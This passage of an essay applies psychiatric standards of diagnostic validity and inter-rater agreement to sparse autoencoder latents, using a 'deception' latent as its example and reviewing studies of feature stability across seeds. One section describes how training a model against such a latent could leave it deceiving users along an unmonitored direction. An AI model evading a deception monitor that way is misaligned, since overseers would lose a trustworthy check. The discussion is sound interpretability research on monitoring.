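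Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. They asked whether patients who recovered after the diagnosis had a mild form of the same illness as those who deteriorated, or a different one. Follow-up and family studies separated the two groups, and Robins and Guze concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness. DSM-III later made a similar division between schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder.

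Other psychiatrists could check part of this. *An overview of Indian research in schizophrenia* describes a 1974 study of 128 patients. The researchers followed up about two-thirds of them, over one and a half to two and a half years. Patients with the factors that Robins and Guze associated with a good prognosis tended to do better. But people with a mild form of schizophrenia would presumably do better too, so the result supports the prediction but doesn't show that there are two illnesses.

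A test can also be circular. According to *How "mood-incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM-III*, Robins believed that the course of the illness mattered much more than the character of the delusions. The Feighner criteria, which his group published in 1972, therefore required at least six months of symptoms before a diagnosis of schizophrenia. It is not very surprising that patients stay ill when the definition admits only people who have already been ill for a long time. Testing the "deception" label on the passages that suggested it would be circular in the same way.

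### The longer lists

In 1980 Kenneth Kendler replaced the phases with validators, meaning kinds of study that provide evidence about a diagnosis. He sorted eight of them by whether they concern the time before, at or after diagnosis. Antecedent validators cover family history, earlier personality, demographic factors and precipitating events. Concurrent validators include psychological tests. Predictive validators cover whether the diagnosis stays the same, how the patient fares in other respects, and how the patient responds to treatment. Kendler used the list to argue that paranoia, meaning a simple delusional disorder, was probably a distinct syndrome and not mild schizophrenia.

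The American Psychiatric Association's guide for proposing changes to DSM-5 lists eleven validators in the same three groups. The additions include environmental risk factors, patterns of comorbidity (which other disorders patients also have) and functional impairment. The guide gives six validators high priority: familial aggregation, biological markers, impairment, diagnostic stability, course of illness and response to treatment. Rodríguez Puente notes that the guide doesn't explain why it prioritizes those six. Anyone proposing a change also has to address reliability, clinical usefulness and possible harm.

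Few diagnoses do well on such lists. A 2009 review, *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, went through Robins and Guze's criteria and found that no laboratory abnormality was specific to any psychiatric disorder, that diagnoses changed over time, and that several disorders ran in the same family. Psychiatric Times is more positive, describing findings as reasonably consistent for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder.

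### Valid, or only useful

Robins and Guze could not predict every patient's outcome, and their family results overlapped. They took this to mean the criteria needed refining. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, point out that there may instead be no natural boundary between good-prognosis and poor-prognosis cases. If so, refinement would never succeed. Family studies can't rule this out, because an illness can run in families and still have no clear boundary with similar illnesses.

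Kendell and Jablensky therefore ask for a zone of rarity, a range between two syndromes where few patients fall. Suppose psychiatrists score 1,000 patients from 0, typical of one syndrome, to 10, typical of the other. If 450 score 3 or less, 450 score 7 or more and only 100 fall in between, there is probably a boundary. If the scores cluster around 5, any dividing line is arbitrary. A few intermediate cases don't rule out a boundary. Some people with Down's syndrome have the extra chromosome in only some of their cells, but the syndrome is still accepted as a distinct category.

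On this view, a syndrome is valid if it has such a boundary, even if its cause is unknown, and validity is all or nothing. Utility is a matter of degree and depends on the user. A diagnosis has utility if it provides nontrivial information about outcome or treatment, or testable ideas about causes. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist on a ward but of little use to a geneticist, who may do better with a broader category. Kendell and Jablensky thought that most diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had utility but had not been shown to be valid, partly because few researchers had done the right studies.

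Kendell and Jablensky's distinction between validity and utility carries over easily to latents, as the difference between a claim about the model and a useful summary. The zone of rarity, a gap between neighbouring categories, is harder to transfer. In hypertension, which they mention, the line between illness and health is arbitrary because blood pressure varies continuously, but blood pressure is still real. A latent's activation is also a number, and deceit may come in degrees, from an evasive answer to an elaborate fraud. The lack of a gap between deceptive and honest text would count against a claim that the model sorts text into those two categories, but not against a claim that it tracks how deceptive the text is.

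### A web of predictions

A researcher can use a list of validators to decide what evidence to collect, but the results she should expect depend on what the category means. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for qualities such as anxiety, which no single measurement fully captures. They proposed that a concept gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other concepts and to things people can observe. These laws may be statistical, and some must involve observations, because otherwise no result could contradict the network.

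Cronbach and Meehl imagine a Test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would presumably sweat too. To choose between the two, one needs results that would differ depending on which trait the test measures. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits this pattern, and the near-zero correlations matter as much to that conclusion as the higher ones.

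A network for "deception" might contain these predictions:

- The latent is active on a poker player's bluff in a sports report, where there is no crime.
- It is inactive when a detective in a crime novel truthfully gives the time.
- Latents that track what a character believes are often active nearby, because a lie differs from a mistake in what the speaker believes.
- Ablating it makes the model worse at continuing a story in which the reader has to remember who is lying, but not at continuing one about a shipwreck.

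The label "crime fiction" would make wrong predictions about the bluff and the detective. However, a failed prediction can have several explanations. If belief latents are not active nearby, the label being tested may be wrong, the belief latents may have misleading labels, or the model may handle lies without representing beliefs. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about two tests that fail to correlate.

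They also show how to set upper and lower limits on a measure's accuracy. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that, in a collection of passages, lies are equally common in crime fiction and elsewhere. The latent's activation correlates at 0.5 with whether a passage is crime fiction and at 0.6 with people's ratings of deceit. At least 25% of its variance then reflects genre, leaving at most 75% for deceit, and the ratings suggest that deceit accounts for at least 36%. The lower limit is tentative because genre may have influenced the raters.

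Cronbach and Meehl see the task as estimating how valid a measure is, whereas Kendell and Jablensky hold that a category is either valid or not. The views are compatible because a latent can be a mediocre measure of a feature that definitely exists, just as an inaccurate thermometer still measures temperature.

Philosophers disagree about whether a network of predictions is enough to establish validity. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account, in which a test is valid only if the quality it measures exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. This is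 a good argument about benchmarks, which measure behavior, but it is weaker for latents, where the claim is about an internal state and researchers can intervene on that state. A network of predictions settles what "deception" should mean, but a claim about a feature also has to satisfy something like Borsboom's condition.

### Pairing the validators with tests

No published work seems to apply the full set of psychiatric validators to SAE features. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, come closest. They translate psychiatric standards of evidence into criteria for machine studies, but they ask whether a state such as "anxiety" in an AI system can teach us about the corresponding condition in humans. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, proposes a classification of disorders in AI models, with names such as "Shell Drift Syndrome",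 which would add more categories that need validation.

The table below therefore combines validators and tests from several sources. The validators come from Robins and Guze, Kendler, the DSM-5 guide, and Kendell and Jablensky. Most of the tests appear in the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues. No published standard supports the pairings or the judgments of fit.

| Evidence about a diagnosis | Test of the "deception" latent | Fit |
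|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Does the label predict where the latent is active in new text, including weak activations? | Close |
| Delimitation from other disorders | Is the latent inactive on near misses, such as honest mistakes? Does the label fit other latents just as well? | Close |
| Agreement between clinicians | Does a dictionary trained from another seed contain the same latent? | Close |
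| Rival definitions of one disorder | Do dictionaries with another loss or size pick out the same passages? | Close |
| Precipitating events | If one changed fact turns a lie into the truth, does the latent switch off? | Fairly close |
| Comorbidity | Which other latents tend to be active with it? | Fairly close |
| Response to treatment | Do ablation and steering change the output as the label predicts? | Fairly close |
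| Laboratory studies | Which weights add the direction, and which respond to it? | Loose |
| Follow-up | Does the latent's activity predict what the model does later? | Loose |
| Functional impairment | How much does ablation affect a task that somebody cares about? | Loose |
| Family studies | Do related models have a matching feature? | Loose |

The family pairing is the loosest. Geneticists know roughly what share of genes two sisters have in common, but nobody has a comparable figure for two language models trained on overlapping text. A model and a further-trained copy of it are closer to parent and child. Two dictionaries trained on one model are, as before, like two doctors with the same patient rather than relatives. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) identifies a problem with comparing them. Researchers usually match latents by the angle between their directions,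 but the encoder determines when a latent is active, so two latents can point the same way and be active on different passages.

Laboratory studies are a loose match because the order of discovery is reversed. Psychiatrists start with behavior and look for something inside the body, whereas SAE features are found inside the model, so much of the independent evidence for them has to come from text and behavior. Follow-up fits poorly because a feature, unlike an illness, has no natural course. Researchers can test whether its activity in one reply predicts a false statement three replies later, or trace it through copies of the model saved at different stages of training, but neither is much like following a patient for two years.

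Some tests in interpretability have no real counterpart in psychiatry. The most important is the null model, in which researchers scramble a language model's weights, train an SAE on the result and check whether its latents are as convincing as those from the original model. Psychiatrists can shuffle symptoms in a spreadsheet, but they can't examine a person whose brain has random connections. Interpretability researchers can also read off every connection through which a signal might pass, which psychiatrists can't do with a brain. Conversely, one of Kendler's validators, the patient's personality before the illness, has no useful equivalent for a latent.

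Which tests a feature needs depends on how strong the claim about it is. Calling it a useful summary doesn't require a null model, but calling it a stable cluster or a known mechanism requires both a null model and tests on near misses. Sensitivity is easy to forget. A latent may be active only on lies but inactive on most of them, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) is about this kind of error.

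### Existing standards for claims about networks

Mechanistic Validity, a framework that appeared online in 2026, is the most detailed standard so far. It covers circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation, but most of it also applies to single latents. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* distinguishes five questions, and the right-hand column here applies them to the running example.

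| Type of validity | Question | For the "deception" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is the claimed thing a coherent concept? | "Deception" has a definition that some result could contradict |
| Measurement | Is the instrument trustworthy? | The latent scores clearly better than a random direction |
| Internal | Does the component do the work? | Ablation stops the behavior, steering produces it, and unrelated tasks are unaffected |
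| External | Does the result hold elsewhere? | The effect appears with other prompts and other strengths of steering |
| Interpretive | Does the evidence justify the story? | Evidence about fictional liars does not become a claim about the model's own intentions |

The order matters because an unclear concept can't be measured, and an untrustworthy measurement can't support a causal conclusion. The framework gives an example from interchange interventions, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. A score of 0.48 in this example is only slightly higher than the 0.44 that random vectors score. The framework ranks claims by five verdicts, from lowest to highest: "proposed", "causally suggestive", "triangulated", "mechanistically supported" and "validated". Each claim is only as strong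 as its weakest dimension. According to the framework, no published work in the field has reached "validated".

Putting measurement before causes repeats an argument from psychiatry. Robert Spitzer, the main architect of DSM-III, held that psychiatrists needed reliable diagnoses before they could test whether those diagnoses were valid. The manual's later history shows that reliability doesn't automatically lead to validity.

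Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience instead. Their underlying principle is that what researchers observe depends partly on how they measure it. They advise treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, so that a researcher who studies one latent also considers whether a group of directions performs the function. They also distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, showing that a part matters from explaining what it does, and individual parts from how they fit together. Finally, they ask what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and whether the answer should change the original choice of unit. Like Robins and Guze, they expect researchers to repeat the process.

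Their songbird example shows how ablation can mislead. A zebra finch's singing falters at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but it recovers after they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions downstream, so it doesn't reveal what the silenced region normally does. Language models can behave similarly, since later components sometimes compensate for an ablation.

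Hu and colleagues separate kinds of question, whereas Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank kinds of evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Associations are on the lowest rung. For example, if a latent is active when a model refuses a request, that supports the claim that one can predict refusal from the latent's layer, but not that the layer computes it. Interventions are on the next rung. If changing the activation produces refusals, that shows the change can cause refusal under the conditions tested. It may not be how the model usually refuses, though, and it may fail against a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards. Counterfactuals are on the top rung, and concern what would have happened on one particular occasion.

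Most of psychiatry's validators, including family history, course, comorbidity and laboratory findings, are associations. Only response to treatment involves an intervention. Interpretability researchers can go beyond association, but a label that accurately predicts a feature's activity on new text is still only evidence of an association.

### How networks differ from patients

A psychiatrist who wants to know whether an event caused a patient's illness can't observe the same patient without the event, so she has to compare groups of people or rely on the timing. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a trained machine can serve as its own comparison, because researchers can copy it exactly and change one thing. Since a language model picks each word partly at random, researchers need repeated runs to find out what it would have written about the hidden debt if the "deception" latent had been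 inactive. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Even with repeated runs, it is hard to know whether the edit removed deception and nothing else.

Copies of a model also make it easy to overestimate the sample size. A study of 500 patients covers 500 brains with separate histories, whereas a study of 500,000 tokens from one model is closer to half a million observations of a single patient. It can establish a great deal about that patient without showing that anyone else has the condition. A latent belongs to one dictionary for one layer of one model, so such a study is acceptable as long as its claims are limited to that dictionary, layer and model.

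In Hacking's looping effects, people change in response to a label. Merely naming a latent doesn't change the model, but using it in training can. Suppose developers penalize the model whenever its "deception" latent is active. The model can lower the penalty by deceiving people less, or by representing deceit along another direction that the latent doesn't pick up. In the second case, using the measure would have made it invalid. Unlike Hacking's loop, this can happen without the model understanding the label, because training favors whatever lowers the penalty.

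Educational testers call this problem coaching, and Cronbach and Meehl report a rule for it. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is still a valid measure of ability, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor one. For the latent, evidence that played no part in the training serves the same purpose as schoolwork. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the latent is active in 60% of the model's false assurances to users before training and in 2% afterwards. If people who check the assurances against the facts find as many false ones as before, the model has learned to give false assurances without activating the latent. Developers who plan to train against a latent therefore need to keep some of their tests out of the training. They should also keep a copy of the earlier model, so that they can run the same lies through both and look for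 the direction that replaced the latent.

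## Checking that the same features come back

In the early 1960s, hospitals in the United States diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than hospitals in Britain, and nobody knew whether the patients differed or the psychiatrists did. The US-UK Diagnostic Project, which began in 1965, had one team of psychiatrists interview newly admitted patients in New York and London using the same questions. In one of its comparisons, the hospitals' own doctors diagnosed schizophrenia in about 62% of the New York patients and 34% of the London patients, while the project team diagnosed it in about 29% and 35%. The patients were much alike, but psychiatrists in the two cities meant different things by "schizophrenia".

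The project also showed filmed interviews to several hundred psychiatrists. About 69% of the Americans but only 2% of the British diagnosed one young man from Brooklyn with schizophrenia. Comparing American psychiatrists only with one another would have shown fair agreement about him and hidden the difference between the two countries.

The explicit criteria of DSM-III were partly a response to results like these. To find out whether such criteria help, researchers need a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

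### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom two clinicians agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree if each said "yes" as often as before but chose the patients at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients (the numbers are made up). Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 75. They disagree on the other 15, with the first clinician alone saying yes to 8 and the second alone saying yes to 7. They agree on 85% of patients, which sounds good. But the first said yes to 18 patients and the second to 17, so by chance they would agree on

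0.18 × 0.17 + 0.82 × 0.83 = 0.71

of them. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. Most of the raw agreement comes from both clinicians saying no most of the time. If they had both said yes to 42 patients and no to 43, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.70.

In the DSM-5 field trials, whose results appeared in 2013, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, at most two weeks apart, without knowing each other's diagnosis. Kappa varied widely:

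| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

The investigators called values from 0.4 to 0.6 good and values from 0.2 to 0.4 questionable, a scale that critics thought too lenient. The result for depression is the most sobering, because its criteria had barely changed since 1980. Having written criteria didn't ensure that two clinicians would apply them the same way. Some earlier trials had reported higher values, but in many of them both clinicians rated the same interview, so differences between interviews couldn't cause disagreement.

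Correcting for chance matters even more for latents than for diagnoses, because each latent is inactive on nearly all text. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in a thousand, and never on the same token, they agree on 99.8% of tokens, but their kappa is approximately zero.

### Matching two dictionaries

For latents, the second clinician is a second dictionary trained from another seed. Its latents come in a different order, so latent number 4,012 in one dictionary has no special connection to number 4,012 in the other. Researchers first have to pair them up. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Their score for two dictionaries of *m* latents is the average over the pairs:

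score = (1/m) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Taking the absolute value counts opposite directions as identical, which can overstate the match because a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it.

Some similarity arises by chance. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within a few multiples of 1/√d of zero. A latent gets to choose the best of *m* candidates, however, and the largest of *m* such cosines is roughly

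√(2 ln(m) / d)

For *m* = 16,384 and *d* = 2,304, this is √(19.4 / 2,304), or about 0.09. Most researchers count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which looks like a very safe margin.

The comparison with chance is less reliable than it looks, because real activations don't spread evenly through the space. The directions of two SAEs trained on the same activations will concentrate where those activations vary most, whether or not the SAEs find the same features. If both dictionaries' directions varied in only 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, the chance level would rise to about 0.4. A fair baseline therefore has to share the overall shape of the activations.

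Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried two stricter comparisons in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In one, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps the angles among its own latents but destroys any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached 0.7. In the other, they set a separate threshold for each kind of dictionary, based on how similar its latents were to randomly chosen ones. The rotation also turns the dictionary away from the part of the space that the activations occupy, so random directions drawn with the same spread as the activations would be a harder baseline to beat.

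The training text matters too. Lim and colleagues gave every run the same text in the same order, as most studies of seeds do, and they suspect that this made the latents easier to match. Using the same text is like having two clinicians rate a single interview. Reusing the seed is an even simpler mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to DeepMind's researchers, every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Earlier work had used that collection to match latents between adjacent layers, and the shared seed may have contributed to its success.

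### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They matched the latents by their decoder directions and then separately by their encoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents passed. For two SAEs of 131,072 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% passed.

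The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, with fewer in between. Kendell and Jablensky look for this kind of gap between syndromes, and here it suggests that the line between shared and unshared latents isn't arbitrary. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as seeds were added, and was still about 35% with nine dictionaries.

Many of these orphans had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was about 0.10. So a label can predict a latent's activity well even when training from another seed produces no such latent.

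Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M and on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. TopK SAEs reached an average cosine similarity of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma. Standard SAEs, which use the loss described earlier, reached only 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Song and colleagues measured an average cosine, using only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose measured the share of latents above a threshold. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. On Pythia-160M, the most consistent TopK setting kept 20 latents active at a time, the lowest number they tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls when more latents are active. The score of 0.82 therefore shows what tuning for consistency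 can achieve, and a downloaded dictionary tuned for reconstruction may score much lower.

The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the standard loss than with TopK, and Song and colleagues found the opposite. Latents that are rarely or never active may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many of them, and they lower the average overlap because training does little to constrain them.

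A theorem also supports the optimists. If no two different codes with at most *k* active latents produce the same activation, then two dictionaries that both perfectly rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. In the smallest experiment by Song and colleagues, with 16 invented features and 3 active at a time, such a set would need 940,800 specially chosen examples. They used 50,000 ordinary ones, and TopK still recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. Different seeds can therefore agree, but an SAE never rebuilds a real model's activations perfectly, so the theorem can't predict how much agreement to expect in real models.

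The condition about codes cannot hold if 2*k* is larger than *d*. Lim and colleagues tested up to this limit. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70M, and called a latent stable if both other runs contained a match of at least 0.7. With 64 latents active at a time, 64% were stable, and with 128, 56% were. With 256, which is half of *d*, 3.4% were stable. Most latents in that last dictionary were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

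Disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that either dictionary is wrong. Song and colleagues created data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. Each SAE matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more latents than there were features, they could represent the same features well in several ways, and different runs learned different ones.

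You can't tell from good reconstruction whether the same latents will come back. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a "full" SAE trained on 500 million activations. After 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the full SAE's. But for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, just 2% of latents strictly matched the full SAE's at that point, and 29% did after 50 million. Anyone who ended training when the loss leveled off would have a dictionary that reconstructs activations well, but most of its latents wouldn't come back.

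Common latents also return more reliably than rare ones. In a TopK dictionary that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. Deception may be rare in the training text, so if a "deception" latent fails to return, it may be because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

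When a latent fails to return, its direction may have been an accident of one run. Another possibility is that both dictionaries describe the same region of the space but divide it differently. A small example with made-up directions shows how this can happen. One dictionary has three latents at right angles:

(1, 0, 0)  (0, 1, 0)  (0, 0, 1)

Another has these three, which are also at right angles to each other:

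(0.67, 0.67, −0.33)  (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67)  (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)

The latents of the two dictionaries span the same subspace, so any activation that can be written as a weighted sum of one set can also be written as a weighted sum of the other, if negative weights are allowed. But every cosine between a latent of the first dictionary and one of the second is either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual rule the dictionaries have no features in common.

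In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the seed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. This per-latent match rate is more useful for checking a single label than an average over the dictionary. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%.

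Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable latents because these are active less often. Removing the stable ones harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. More training reduced their number at first, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

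The unstable latents were far from random as a group, though, since the main directions of variation among those in one dictionary accounted well for the unstable latents in another. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary features with nearly every seed but found those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. A shared subspace is therefore enough to produce unstable latents, although, as they acknowledge, this doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real model arises that way.

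The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so finding a direction inside it is weak evidence by itself.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary, where many others point nearly the same way, tended to be more stable across seeds. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the more crowded one was the stable one about 82% of the time. Activation frequency identified the stable one only 61% of the time. They had expected crowded latents to be the least stable, because different seeds could divide up a crowded region in different ways.

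In the crowded regions that Lim and colleagues studied, a new seed seems to recover the same latent, not just one of many nearby directions. They compared when matched latents were active and found that the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a latent and its second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. This doesn't refute the shared-subspace explanation, because a subspace can be shared without being crowded, but it does mean that the explanation needs to be tested on the particular latents in question.

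Crowding is useful in practice because it can be measured from a single training run. A rule based on crowding and five other measurements from one run picked the stable latent 87% of the time. Someone who can't retrain a dictionary could use the rule to decide which latents to examine more closely. But the rule needs to be calibrated for each family of models. When Lim and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 without adjusting for the different scale of the measurements, it did worse than chance.

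### A theory that predicts agreement

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most ambitious case for stable features. They suppose that a model builds each representation by adding a few directions from a fixed list, and they call these directions atomic features. They prove that if the inputs combine these features in enough different ways, the list is unique in a strong sense: any shorter list that still describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once.

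A real dictionary will usually be smaller than the list of atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore ask what an SAE with room for only *m* latents would learn. Let *p* be the share of texts in which a given atom is present, and let *T(m)* be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. Their answer is that the SAE recovers the atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant *C*. Small dictionaries should thus contain the commonest atoms, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. The proof assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. If deception and secrecy always appeared together, no SAE could separate them.

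To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for one model and 69% for the other had matches in every larger dictionary. When they trained 16,384-latent dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of latents matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and typically only about 1% did.

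These results go well beyond what the theorem guarantees. If the atoms' frequencies are proportional to their rank to the power −1.5, the number of atoms that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only as the cube root of its size. For 4,096 latents that is 16, up to a constant factor, whereas Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000 persistent latents in each model. The agreement needs another explanation, and the atoms may be easier to recover than the proof assumes. Principal component analysis is also an easy baseline to beat, since its directions must all be perpendicular and a modest change in the data can turn many of them at once.

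About 70% of latents persist here, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 30% in Llama. Much of the difference comes from the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues retrained some of their own dictionaries with new seeds and found that the share of latents that matched fell steeply as the dictionaries got larger. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of only 15 latents, and 93% of them matched between seeds.

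 That result fits the trend in the other studies:

| Latents in the dictionary | Source of the activations | Latents matched under a new seed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Reasoning model, by sentence | 93% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | Embedding model | 92% | Peng and colleagues |
| 4,096 | Embedding model | 87% | Peng and colleagues |
| 32,768 | Embedding model | 54% | Peng and colleagues |
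| 32,768 | Pythia-160M | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| 131,072 | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

At 32,768 latents, the only size that both studies report, the gap is about 12 percentage points. The difference in matching methods may explain some of it. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, which can only lower the figure. But when Peng and colleagues matched latents by their activations instead, 60% and 66% of those in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted, so the choice of decoder directions doesn't create the whole effect.

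Whether two latents count as the same feature can in principle depend on whether they are compared by direction or by activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, and that latents with directions at right angles can be active in exactly the same pattern. In practice the two measures often agree, as Lim and colleagues found. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) likewise reports that several methods for finding features in an image model ranked the same for consistency whether the latents were matched by direction or by activity.

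Matching directions are weaker evidence that two latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing either latent of a matched pair changes an image model's output in the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. No pairs with a random decoder passed, so the matches are informative, but a cosine above 0.7 can't replace a test of effects.

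The embedding models may account for the rest of the gap. The unstable latents in GPT-2 often responded to fragments of words, and an embedding, which summarizes a whole text, probably contains less of that detail. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on the internal activations of language models. Until someone does, their results are good evidence for persistent directions in embeddings but only suggestive evidence about a "deception" latent in the middle of a chat model. An embedding is also the final output of its model, so researchers can't confirm a direction by showing that later layers use it.

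### What agreement licenses

Agreement between runs puts an upper limit on how well a latent can track a feature. Suppose the activations of the "deception" latents from two seeds correlate at *r*, and both latents track the real feature equally well. Unless their errors tend to cancel out, neither latent can correlate with the feature at more than √r, which is 0.70 when *r* is 0.49. A latent that correlates only weakly with its counterpart therefore tracks the feature poorly, even if the ten passages that activate it most strongly are persuasive.

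There is no corresponding lower limit, because two runs can produce the same error. If the loss produces a merged latent such as "deceptive secrecy", it may do so with every seed, and *r* could be close to 1. American psychiatrists in the 1960s similarly shared a broad idea of schizophrenia, and it took psychiatrists with different training to expose the error.

Dictionaries that differ in size, training text and the order of that text share fewer causes of error than dictionaries that differ only in seed, so agreement among them is stronger evidence. They are still trained with the same loss, however. Someone who finds the "deception" latent in dictionaries of several sizes, trained on several collections of text, can say that it isn't an accident of one run, but not whether it is a product of the method.

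Anyone reporting a result for one latent should also report how often that latent returns in new runs, because the average cosine for the whole dictionary can be 0.80 even if a "deception" latent never came back. The number of runs also matters. A latent that returns half the time has a one in four chance of appearing in both of two new runs, which would make it look perfectly stable. Its chance of appearing in all of ten new runs is about one in a thousand.

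If the latent doesn't return, the researcher can check whether its direction lies within a subspace that does, using random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. A positive result would support a claim about the subspace. The label would then need testing again, because a subspace that contains information about deception may contain much else. A monitor built on the subspace would have to read several directions together instead of the single latent first labeled "deception".

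## Ruling out features that the method creates

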